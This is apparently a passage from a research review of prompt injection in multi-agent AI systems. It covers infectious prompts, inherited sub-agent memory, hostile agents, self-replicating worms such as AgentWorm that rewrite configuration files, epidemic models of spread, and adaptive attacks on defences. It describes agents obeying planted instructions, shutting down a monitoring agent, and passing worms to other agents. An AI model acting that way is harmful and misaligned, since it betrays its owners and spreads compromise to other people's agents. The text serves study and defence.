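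The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The percentages appear to be shares of the failed attacks, so they don't show how many attacks each model ignored. For example, if 10 of 100 attacks failed against GPT-4o and 80 of 100 failed against GPT-3.5, then 66% of the first group and 9% of the second would both be about seven ignored attacks. With other numbers of failed attacks, GPT-4o might have ignored more or fewer than GPT-3.5.

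### Infection in a simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also tested agents with no fixed order. In a simulated town, 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents met in random pairs and talked. The researchers infected one agent at the start by replacing its system prompt. The agents did not share memories, so the prompt could spread only through conversation.

Each agent retrieved three of its memories at a time, chosen for how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10 and gave the infectious prompt a low rating. The researchers therefore added a sentence to the prompt telling any model that rates memories to give this one the top score. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 1.94 to 10.00, and GPT-3.5's from 1.00 to 9.84. Without that sentence, other memories displaced the prompt and the infection died out after three turns.

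With the sentence, the infection reached every resident, by turn 4.7 in the town of 10, turn 6.3 in the town of 20 and about turn 10.7 in the town of 50. It spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A simple model of random meetings explains this shape:

expected new infections per turn = p × I × (N − I) ÷ (N − 1)

Here N is the number of residents, I is the number infected, and p is the chance that an infected resident infects a healthy one when they talk. In a town of 50 with p = 1, the formula gives one new infection when one resident is infected, about 13 when 25 are, and one when 49 are. The number is low in the last case because nearly all conversations are between infected residents.

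A town five times as large took only a little over twice as long to infect, and the paper describes this as more efficient spread in larger populations. But any process that multiplies would show the same pattern. An infection that doubled every turn would cover 10 residents in four turns and 50 in six. All the residents also ran on the same model with the same memory system, so a prompt that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. A more varied population might be harder to infect. Spread between agents with different owners, for example by e-mail, depends on the same kind of copying.

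### Trust in other agents and in the orchestrator

A model may respond differently to the same request depending on who makes it. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models complied with 100% of malicious requests from other agents. Some of these models resisted the identical request when it was injected directly. This may be because developers have given models less guidance about other agents. The instruction hierarchy described earlier, for example, has no level for messages from other agents.

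The orchestrator is an attractive target because it decides which agent does what. If an attacker can influence that decision, they no longer have to persuade the agent that holds the dangerous tool. Nagaraja and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers manipulated a team's control flow so that one agent passed untrusted input to another, which then ran malicious code. According to Cai and colleagues, Triedman and colleagues treat related failures as confused deputy problems.

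In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured attacks on an orchestrator's decisions in a six-agent team that analysed financial documents. The attacks made the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent in 32% of attempts, corrupted how it combined results in 28%, and kept it from ending a compromised job in 24%. Each rate is the highest among three models from 2024. Sending work to the wrong agent can remove a safeguard without attacking it, for instance when a task that needs a compliance check goes to a coding agent without such rules.

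### Sub-agents that inherit their parent's memory

Cai and colleagues examined OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, three open-source frameworks that let an agent create new agents while it works. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent with its own ongoing conversation started with a copy of its parent's whole context, including the chat history and tool settings.

Let m(a) be the memory of agent *a*, and let ε be an injected instruction. If every new agent copies its parent's full memory, then

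ε ∈ m(first agent) implies ε ∈ m(b) for every later descendant b.

The attacker's text doesn't need to include instructions for replicating itself, because the framework copies it to descendant agents. Each descendant may or may not obey the injected instruction.

To demonstrate the problem, the researchers gave OpenClaw's main agent a harmless rule to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had the main agent create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the sub-agent about the file, but when it received a message containing "popcorn", it read the file and reported its contents.

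Removing an injection from the parent doesn't remove it from sub-agents that already exist, since each has its own copy. Cai and colleagues propose that sub-agents check a shared log of withdrawn information before acting on anything they inherited. They also propose dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments and giving each sub-agent only the segments its role requires. This would depend on accurate labelling, which the paper leaves to future work.

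In another demonstration, a sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin complied with a request to shut down a second sub-agent that was tracking it. The two had the same parent, and neither had been given authority over the other. An attacker could use the same weakness to shut down an agent that checks the others' work. A third test showed that a sub-agent created for an unrelated purpose could make a disguised program executable and set it to run whenever the user logged in.

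The researchers reproduced the problems with models from five more companies, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, which suggests that changing the model would not fix them. However, they report no success rates, so it is unclear how often the problems occur. Hermes and Agent Zero were less exposed to inherited injections because they start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role. An injection reaches the sub-agent only if the parent includes it in that prompt.

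### Is a team safer than one agent?

A team of agents could be safer than a single agent because several agents have a chance to notice an attack, or less safe because each agent sees only part of the task. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with five team designs, all using GPT-4o. Three designs had a central orchestrator, and in the other two, agents passed work directly to one another.

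The tests came from four benchmarks. RedCode contains requests for risky code, SafeArena contains requests for harmful tasks on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm contains requests for other harmful uses of tools. Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds a malicious instruction to a harmless user request. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the system fully completed the harmful task.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Magentic-One (central) | LangGraph (central) | OpenAI Agents (central) | Swarm (decentralised) | LangGraph (decentralised) |
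|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 62.5 | 83.7 | 52.8 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 24.5 |
| ASB | 81.5 | 92.5 | 75.6 | 70.7 | 99.0 | 84.0 |
| SafeArena | 46.0 | 33.6 | 16.8 | – | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| AgentHarm | 57.3 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 65.9 | 27.6 |

The teams did better than the single agent in 12 of the 19 comparisons and worse in seven. One of the 12 is doubtful, because the four outcome rates for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113%. On ASB, the only one of the four benchmarks built around injected instructions, three of the five teams did worse. But those instructions arrived in the user's request, so none of these results measures how well a team resists instructions in text that one of its agents retrieves.

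A low completion rate on harmful tasks can also mean that the team tried them and failed. The decentralised LangGraph team completed 24.5% of the harmful RedCode tasks, but it attempted and failed another 40.7%. It refused about 35%, compared with about 28% for the single agent. The improvement on SafeArena owed more to refusals, since the centralised LangGraph team refused 58% of the tasks and the single agent refused 20%.

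Arora and colleagues also looked for where safeguards failed. Magentic-One's orchestrator gives its sub-agents very small steps, such as opening a site or clicking a button. On SafeArena, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% for the centralised LangGraph team, whose sub-agents receive larger pieces of the task and can more easily see its purpose. In 4.7% of Magentic-One's RedCode runs and 1.4% of LangGraph's, a sub-agent objected but the team carried on anyway, for example by giving the work to another sub-agent. A language model classified the runs, so these percentages may contain errors.

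The furniture shop's messaging agent has the same difficulty as Magentic-One's sub-agents, because nothing in its assignment shows that one of the addresses came from a delivery remark. Researchers have proved that individually secured agents can form an insecure team, so protecting each agent separately may not be enough.

### When every agent reads the same record

Discussion between agents should help most when they make different mistakes. If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. This advantage disappears if the same text misleads all of them.

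Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested this with medical examination questions. They ended the patient's record, which every agent read, with a passage arguing for a particular wrong answer. Some passages gave the model an instruction, while others imitated clinical opinion, such as a note reporting that specialists agreed on a treatment. The study tested two team systems, MDAgents, which gives each case to one clinician agent or to a team depending on the case's complexity, and MedAgents, which has specialists discuss every case until they agree.

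The researchers counted an attack as successful when it changed the system's answer from the correct one to the attacker's. With Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against a single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, they succeeded 52.2% of the time against a single model and 60.9% against MDAgents. Without an attack, most agents in the Llama teams agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases. With the injected passage, they did so in almost two thirds of cases, and the wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's.

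In cases where a system had followed the injected passage, the same model rejected that passage 84% to 89% of the time when asked separately to compare it with the patient's findings. Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this result. One model separates findings, such as test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement supports the team's decision, another model checks all the judgements against the findings alone. The software deletes any that fail, and the team decides again.

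This lowered attack success against MDAgents to 3.7% with Qwen and 7.4% with Llama, and accuracy without an attack hardly changed. But an attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with Qwen, across the single model and MDAgents. The defence also assumes the findings are true, so it can't detect a false laboratory value.

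### A hostile agent and a planted text

An injection may take over an agent completely instead of inserting a single instruction. The agent can then argue with the others, answer their objections and try again. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) compares this threat with that of planted text. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five simulated teams, including a travel service and a software company, and 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files.

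In the hostile-agent test, the researchers instructed one agent to keep playing its normal role while persuading the others to carry out the harmful action. They left out cases where the hostile agent could have carried out the action alone. In the other two tests, all agents were honest, and a fixed attack text appeared either in the user's request or in a tool's output. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

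| Model | Hostile agent | Text in user's request | Text in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 67.6 | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 81.7 | 64.1 | 30.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7 | 57.8 | 37.7 |
| Command-R | 48.6 | 35.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 37.6 |

For most models, the hostile agent was the most effective of the three attacks and the corrupted tool the least. The three were almost equally effective against Qwen3, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning. Hostile agents succeeded 75.5% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 62.4% against the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The larger Llama model was likewise easier to manipulate than the smaller one, which fits the pattern Lee and Tiwari reported.

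Nöther and colleagues' counting method exaggerates the hostile agent's lead over planted text. They let each agent in a team play the attacker in turn and counted the harmful action as achieved if any run succeeded. If a team had four positions, each with an independent 30% chance of success, this method would give a success rate of 76%. The planted text had no such set of positions. The tool-output test also left out one of the five teams because it had no tools. A hostile agent may well be more persuasive than a fixed text, but the table can't show by how much.

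The five teams also had different structures. With most models, the teams with a central planner or a fixed speaking order seemed safer than the one with several layers of management. But each team had different tasks and tools, so the structure may not have caused the difference. The software company also had a central agent, yet attacks on it succeeded more than 80% of the time with four of the eight models.

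### Defences applied to messages

Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called tagging, in which the software puts the sending agent's name in front of each message. Tagging alone reduced attack success by only 5%, since a model can still follow an instruction in a message labelled with its sender. Another defence, which marks agents' messages with a special symbol, at first stopped every attack. After the researchers altered the attack text to get around the symbol, the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

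Combining defences worked much better. Tagging plus the special symbol stopped all the attacks, and tagging plus a warning never to modify the user's instructions reduced the attacks' success rate to 3%. Tagging may need a second measure because a tag identifies the sender but doesn't specify how the model should handle the sender's requests. All the attacks were hand-written, and Lee and Tiwari acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get past the defences.

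A separate agent can also monitor the team's messages and end the job if another agent seems hostile. In the BAD-ACTS tests, this reduced attack success by 27% for GPT-4.1 and by 63% for Mistral Nemo, compared with the undefended team. If the 27% is a proportion of GPT-4.1's original 75.5% success rate, more than half of the attacks would still succeed. The monitor did not noticeably lower the quality of normal work.

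Paul and Nandy tested four defences in their six-agent team, separately and together. Signing attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, along with a record of which agents contributed to it. Sanitising checks the format and length of every message entering or leaving an agent and uses a classifier to look for instructions. Role-limited access uses software outside the model to restrict each agent to the tools its job requires. Anomaly detection looks for unusual communication, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

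The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which an agent went beyond its permitted role.

| Defence | Attack in user input | In tool results | In messages between agents | On the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rules only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Sanitising | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
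| Role-limited tools | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The paper reports that the four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% figure is the average over the 14 kinds of attack, but the same average with all four defences is 3.2%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The starting average of 31.2% probably overstates the danger to a current team. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three for each kind of attack. Those rates may come from different models, so their average may not describe any one system. Newer models can do much better even without such defences. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted all 949 of Peters-Gill and colleagues' fixed attacks.

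Signing alone reduced attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%. This result is also hard to explain, and the paper doesn't explain it. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, so it stops an outsider from inserting a forged one. But an agent that has followed an injection still has its key and can sign whatever it writes. If the furniture shop's database agent summarised the fake audit notice, its report would carry a valid signature. The record of contributors could help if it also showed that the request came from an order form, and if the orchestrator's software acted on that.

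It is equally odd that sanitising had no effect on those attacks, although the sanitiser checked every message between agents. Its classifier also raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless inputs. If errors were independent, the paper's example of a job with 15 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Sanitising added only about 0.2 seconds to a job that normally took 4.8 seconds.

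It is clearer why limiting each agent to the tools for its role works, because an agent can't call a tool that the software withholds, whatever instructions it has read. Paul and Nandy report that this limit stopped every attempt they observed to use a tool outside an agent's role. Like the tool limits tested on AgentDojo, it does much less to prevent misuse of a permitted tool, such as the messaging agent's e-mail tool.

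## Self-replicating prompts between separately owned agents

If the furniture shop discovers that an injected instruction is passing between its three agents, it can shut them all down and clear their memories, but it can't do that for the courier whose assistant reads the shop's e-mails, or for the courier's other customers. Each owner chooses their own settings, sees only their own logs, and may not know that anything is wrong. An agent that one owner cleans up may be reinfected the next day by an agent whose owner hasn't done so. Lee and Tiwari controlled every resident of their simulated town, but agents with different owners meet through e-mail, group chats and marketplaces for add-ons, where no common operator can stop the spread.

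### Morris II, a worm for e-mail assistants

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The Morris worm of 1988 spread across the early internet within hours by exploiting programming errors and weak passwords (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a successor that consisted only of text.

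Morris II targeted e-mail assistants that look up related messages before drafting a reply. The attacker sends an e-mail containing a self-replicating prompt. When an assistant retrieves that e-mail, the prompt makes it leak private data and forward the prompt to the next assistant. Morris II had no lasting control over an assistant, because it could act only when a search retrieved it. The test systems were much simpler than today's agents.

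Cohen and colleagues also built a detector for self-replicating prompts. According to Wang and Saxena, it caught all of them in the original tests and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless inputs. But assistants have no equivalent of the software patch that makes a computer immune to an ordinary worm, because Morris II exploited their ability to follow instructions.

### How AgentWorm takes hold of an agent

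In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm that stays in the agent's own settings. It targets OpenClaw, the open-source framework in which Cai and colleagues found sub-agents inheriting their parents' memory. People run their own copies and connect them to chat services. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each copy keeps its standing instructions in text files that the agent can edit. The software adds these instructions to the system prompt at the start of every session without checking who wrote them.

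The worm works in three stages:

1. **Persistence.** An infected agent persuades another agent to add some supposed setup steps to its main configuration file. If the second agent complies, a stranger's text gains the authority of a system prompt.
2. **Execution.** At the next restart, the software loads the file and the agent carries out the steps.
3. **Passing on.** A further rule in the file makes the agent send the same request to others when it posts in a shared channel.

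The researchers tested three routes, in which the infected agent shared a link to a web page containing the steps, recommended an add-on whose installation instructions contained them, or wrote them out in the chat. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, come from a public marketplace that scans them for malware but doesn't require anyone to review them. For each route, the researchers tried three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched further orders from the attacker's website.

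### What happened in 2,250 trials

Zhang and colleagues ran every combination of route and payload 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, they infected one agent themselves on an isolated network and then let it talk to an uninfected one. The infected agent had up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the text, executed the payload after a restart and later passed the worm on. The table shows success rates in percent.

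| Route | Minimax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Nemotron-3-Super | Kimi-K2.5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | 66 | 73 | 39 | 42 | 37 | 51 |
| Add-on | 91 | 89 | 90 | 87 | 53 | 82 |
| Text in chat | 96 | 71 | 39 | 39 | 31 | 55 |
| All routes | 84 | 78 | 56 | 56 | 40 | 63 |

Add-ons were the most reliable route overall. GLM-5 resisted most requests that arrived by chat or web link but followed the add-on's instructions 90% of the time. However, the researchers list "pre-installed skill packages" among the scripted parts of the experiment, so the 82% may not account for agents or owners who would have declined to install the add-on.

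The worm also succeeded more often when it made repeated attempts in a conversation. Kimi-K2.5's rate rose from 22% after one attempt to 40% after three, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 54% to 78%.

The results suggest that the worm's success depended on its payload, although the researchers conclude that it did not. The worm succeeded 69% of the time when it collected information and 57% when it fetched further instructions. For GLM-5 with text in the chat, the rates were 62% and 16%, so the content of the instructions affected how at least some models responded.

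None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some models from those companies resist simpler injections much better, as GPT-5.5 did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, but these trials don't show how they would respond to repeated persuasion by another agent.

### Why some copies degrade

To study longer chains, Zhang and colleagues let the worm pass through up to five agents in succession. They ran 30 chains for each route, apparently all with Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model. Chains using add-ons averaged 4.8 hops, with a success rate of 96% per hop. The figures were 4.1 hops and 86% for web links, and 3.0 hops and 74% for text in the chat.

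The worm's instructions don't degrade when they spread through a link or an add-on, because every agent fetches the same original file. If they spread as text in the chat, each agent has to write them out again, and language models tend to paraphrase. Over several hops, a "Coordinator directive" could turn into a "Peer suggestion", and the steps for changing the configuration file became vaguer. The infected agent compared the new copy with the original word for word, as the worm instructed, but this didn't prevent the decline.

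Paraphrasing can also help an attacker, because a filter that searches for exact text will miss a reworded copy. A defender can block a web page or remove an add-on from the marketplace, which would stop new infections by those routes everywhere, but text in the chat has no such central source.

### The controls that owners left off

In all 90 trials that tested persistence, the worm was still in the configuration file after five restarts. Zhang and colleagues then tested several ways of stopping it on four of the models.

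Adding warnings to the agent's instructions helped only somewhat. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. The strictest version, which forbade the agent to change its own files because of a message, web page or add-on, lowered it to 37%. The agent read the warning and the worm's steps in the same trusted instructions, and often followed the steps.

OpenClaw also has controls in code, one of which restricts the commands the agent may run. This restriction stopped every payload, but the worm still saved itself in 75% of trials and passed itself on in 70%, because the agent edits files and sends messages without using the blocked command tool. Zhang and colleagues use the term "asymptomatic carriers" for such agents, whose owners would see no damage while the agents continued to infect others.

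The other control is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's tools run. Changes to the configuration file stay inside the sandbox, and the software discards them when the session ends. The attack failed in every trial with the sandbox. The researchers did not measure how much ordinary work an agent can still do in the sandbox, which matters because many people use OpenClaw to change files on their computer.

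To find out how many owners use these controls, they collected the OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub by 27 April 2026. They found 104 files and could analyse 82. None of these turned on the sandbox, and three restricted commands. None of the 50 files from active deployments or users' backups used either control. However, 29 of the 36 backups required authentication, which limits who can connect to the agent but doesn't stop a malicious message in a channel the agent already reads.

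Even if these 50 files were a random sample, the true share of users with a sandbox could be as high as 7%. The sample is not random, since people who publish their settings may differ from those who don't, and it is small compared with 40,000 copies. Still, the survey suggests that a control may not protect many owners if they have to switch it on themselves. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then chose a weaker setting.

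### A worm that crosses between frameworks

A worm written for OpenClaw might fail on other software. When Zhang and colleagues moved theirs to Hermes, a scanner for add-ons blocked the original payloads every time. After they rewrote the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) describes a worm that needed no such adaptation. Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks, which they do not name because the developers were still working on fixes. A program searched each framework's source code for files or memory stores that an agent can write to and the software later loads into a prompt, and found 31. Lists of scheduled tasks were the most useful to an attacker because some frameworks load them at regular intervals, even if nobody has sent the agent a message.

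After one initial message, the worm spread through three agents without human action, both within each framework and between different ones. Zha and Wang also used language models to search for attack texts whose effect survives summarising and paraphrasing. These texts kept more of their effect than ordinary ones, so the degradation in AgentWorm's chat messages may not reliably stop a worm from spreading. They report 100% compliance for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without saying how many trials they ran, and they report most other results only as success or failure. The study shows that a worm can spread across platforms, but not how often it would.

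Their defence targets a sequence of three events:

untrusted text enters a saved file → the software loads that file into a prompt → the agent takes a high-risk action

Blocking any step breaks the chain. The software marks each file that contains untrusted text and doesn't load it into a prompt while the agent can send messages, run commands or change its settings. The agent can't edit its core configuration. It can propose new memories, but only short, structured entries without instructions enter its trusted memory. If it has to read something untrusted, such as an e-mail, the software blocks high-risk actions afterwards or requires approval for them.

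Zha and Wang prove that no worm of this kind can complete the sequence if four conditions hold. The software must check every relevant read and action, the marks must survive restarts, the system must start from files known to be clean, and the model must be unable to remove a mark. The proof also assumes the software denies risky actions outright. If the software instead asks the owner for approval, as the design allows, the owner can approve the worm's next message.

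The researchers tested the defence in one framework, where it stopped all the demonstrated attacks. They say that normal work continued but give no measurements. The rules look restrictive for an agent in a group chat, because once it has read someone else's message, sending one counts as a high-risk action. Separate ownership also limits the defence, since the guarantee covers only agents that run it. A shop that installs it protects itself and stops passing the worm on, but neighbours without it can still infect one another.

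### The reproduction number

The large-scale figures in this literature for how far these worms spread are projections from laboratory trials, made with epidemiological models of disease. Nobody has released the worms among 40,000 real agents to measure their spread directly.

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects before it recovers, when all the others are still healthy. An outbreak can grow if R₀ is above 1, but it dies out if R₀ is below 1 because each generation of infections is smaller than the last.

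As in the simulated town, the infection slows as healthy contacts run out. If a share *i* of all agents is infected and everyone mixes evenly, only 1 − *i* of the contacts are healthy. The infection stops growing when each infected agent replaces itself exactly once:

R₀ × (1 − i) = 1, so i = 1 − 1/R₀

This is the equilibrium share. Individual agents continue to recover and catch the infection again, but the total stays the same.

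Zhang and colleagues assume that each infected agent has five contacts per cycle, or round of interaction. This gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 new infections per cycle at Kimi-K2.5's success rate of 0.40, and 4.2 at Minimax-M2.5's rate of 0.84. The paper sometimes calls these numbers R₀, but they cover only one cycle, whereas R₀ covers the whole time an agent stays infected, which may be many cycles.

To calculate the equilibrium, the researchers convert the figures per cycle into continuous rates. At 2.0 new infections per cycle, one infected agent becomes three, and a quantity that triples in one cycle grows at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95% remain, and the recovery rate is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. The ratio of these two rates is the reproduction number for the whole infection:

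R₀ = ln(1 + 2.0) ÷ −ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 21.4

| Success per contact | New infections per cycle | Recovery per cycle | R₀ | Equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 21.4 | 95% |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 37% |
| 0.84 | 4.2 | 0.05 | 32.1 | 97% |
| 0.84 | 4.2 | 0.50 | 2.38 | 58% |

In the lower case, raising recovery from 5% to 50% per cycle reduces the infected share from about 95% to 37%. In this model, 1 − 1/R₀ is also the share of agents that would have to be immune from the start to prevent an outbreak. Reaching that share would be hard if 40,000 owners each had to turn on a sandbox, but much easier if the framework turned it on by default, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

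The 37% depends heavily on the conversion to continuous rates, under which owners can clean up an agent in the same cycle it was infected. If recovery has to wait until the next cycle, R₀ is 2.0 ÷ 0.50 = 4, and the equilibrium share is 75%. That calculation counts a healthy agent twice if two infected agents reach it in the same cycle, and correcting for this lowers the share to about 60%. With slow recovery, the share is above 90% whether or not recovery has to wait.

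The paper also gives inconsistent estimates of how long a population of Minimax agents would take to become almost completely infected. One is about five cycles, and the other is seven or eight. The longer estimate is more plausible, because starting from one agent and multiplying by 5.2 each cycle gives only about 3,800 infections after five cycles, less than a tenth of the 40,000.

### How well the assumptions hold

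The assumption of five contacts per cycle isn't based on measurements of OpenClaw users. It is also demanding, because the success rates allow for three attempts of up to eight turns each. Kimi-K2.5's success rate after one attempt was 0.22, so five contacts would produce only 1.1 new infections per cycle. With 50% recovery, the same formula then gives an equilibrium of about 7% instead of 37%.

Another simplification makes the projection too low. A trial counted as successful only if the payload ran, but an agent can infect others without running it. Kimi-K2.5 passed the worm on in 55% of trials, so five contacts would produce about 2.75 new infections rather than the projected 2.0.

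The assumption of even mixing is unrealistic, and it could overestimate or underestimate how far an infection spreads. Many agents may talk only to their owner and a few colleagues, so an infection could run out of uninfected contacts locally before reaching most of the population. But one agent that posts in a channel with thousands of members could infect far more than five others. Wang and Saxena cite older work on networks in which a few members have very many connections. In such networks, an infection can persist even if it rarely passes from one member to the next.

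In their model, the reproduction number is the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that a reader follows the instruction and passes it on. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 10.7% of injections in the LivePI benchmark. With ten readers, this would give a reproduction number of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for a lasting outbreak. A single infected agent would still have only a 14% chance of starting one, because the first few copies may all fail. With 20 readers, the chance rises to 85%. These are upper estimates, because the benchmark did not test whether Claude would pass the instruction on.

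The assumption that the success rate stays constant conflicts with AgentWorm's chains, in which text copied through the chat became less effective. The assumption fits links and add-ons better, at least until someone removes the source. Success would probably also fall in a busy channel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other messages would distract agents from the worm's request and that people might notice it, so they expect the worm to spread more slowly in practice.

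Finally, in the model, recovered agents have no lasting immunity. This is reasonable when an owner only restores an old configuration file, because the next message can infect the agent again. But turning on the sandbox after an infection does protect the agent against this attack. If enough owners did so, or if OpenClaw changed its defaults, the worm would run out of agents to infect and the equilibrium would disappear.

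### Outbreaks that start without an attacker

An epidemic model can also describe an agent that starts misbehaving on its own. Wu, Ying and colleagues proposed such a model in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* in September 2026, prompted by reports of OpenAI agents coordinating through message boards. They distinguish mutation, contagion and recovery. Mutation occurs when an agent spontaneously turns to a forbidden strategy with no change to the model's weights, and contagion occurs when another agent reads about that strategy and adopts it.

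Even a very rare mutation can become likely in a large population, just as an attacker becomes more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. Whether the mutation spreads depends on R₀. In the simplest case, R₀ is the number of agents that receive the strategy while the first agent is still affected, multiplied by the chance that each adopts it. For populations that mix different models, Wu and colleagues instead calculate R₀ from a table of how many agents of one type an agent of another type infects.

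An agent recovers when it corrects itself or when an operator isolates or resets it, and in either case it can later be reinfected. The account shares this assumption about reinfection with AgentWorm, but it treats self-correction as something to measure. AgentWorm's configuration files showed no self-correction, perhaps because the agents had no reason to question instructions that appeared to come from their owners.

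Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks, either normally, with a direct request to do something forbidden, or with a record of unfinished work to continue, in which the forbidden action was the next step. Across the four models in the main comparison, agents took the forbidden action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, 10% to 90% of tasks with a direct request, and 40% to 95% of tasks with unfinished work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, took it in 40% of tasks with a direct request and 85% of tasks with unfinished work. An agent may therefore continue a harmful plan even if it would rarely start one.

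These percentages can't be used as infection rates in an epidemic model. The researchers used a model with weakened safeguards to produce the unfinished work, and they did not test whether the receiving agent would pass the strategy on. They also ran each task only once per condition, and no harm in 20 tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 14%. An agent that does no harm also hasn't always recovered. In a follow-up with shortened records, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did nothing forbidden but completed no task safely, because it timed out or left the work unfinished.

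The study also found that two supposedly separate agents in one widely used test system, running in different containers on the same computer, could exchange data over a shared network that the software had set up by default. A count of intended contacts would have missed that link. To estimate R₀ for a real population, researchers would have to record which agents read which messages, what each agent then did and passed on, and how long it took to recover.

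## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence

Suppose the furniture shop tests its agents against a set of planted notices, and none of the notices works. The test covers only the notices its developers thought of. An outsider whose fake audit notice fails can place another order, reword the delivery remark and see whether the customer list arrives this time.

An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the defended system behaves. Security testers usually assume that this attacker also knows how the defence works, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. If a defence works only against people who haven't heard of it, its owner can't tell when it will stop working.

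Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language-model researchers have neglected the need to test defences against attacks adapted to them. Image-recognition researchers learned this lesson over many years, as variants of known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. Yet in many papers on language-model defences, researchers reuse old attack texts or run a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

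### How an attacker searches

In an adaptive attack, the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one came to the goal, uses the best to write the next batch, and repeats the process. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, which differ mainly in how they produce new texts.

Gradient search needs access to the model's weights. It estimates how swapping each token would change the probability of the output the attacker wants, then makes the most promising swaps. This works less well on text than on images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. The researchers found it unreliable and used it against only one defence.

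The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. The attacking model proposed a text, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session. After many sessions, training adjusted its weights so that it wrote high-scoring texts more often. The researchers also gave it the part of each defence's paper that explains the method.

In search guided by a language model, the attacking model's weights stay the same. A program keeps a pool of earlier attempts, gives the model a few of them with their results, and prompts it to write better ones. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, so the program can select the most promising attempts to develop even when all of them have failed.

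Human attackers adapt by reading the agent's response and working out what went wrong. They are slower than programs but often more inventive.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly designed to stop jailbreaks, and the attacks on these succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. The other ten are designed to stop prompt injection.

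They tested most of the injection defences on 80 cases from three of AgentDojo's four suites. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate (%) of AgentDojo's fixed "important message", followed by that of guided search with up to 800 attempts per case.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
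| Marking untrusted text | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Repeating the user's task | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI detector | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
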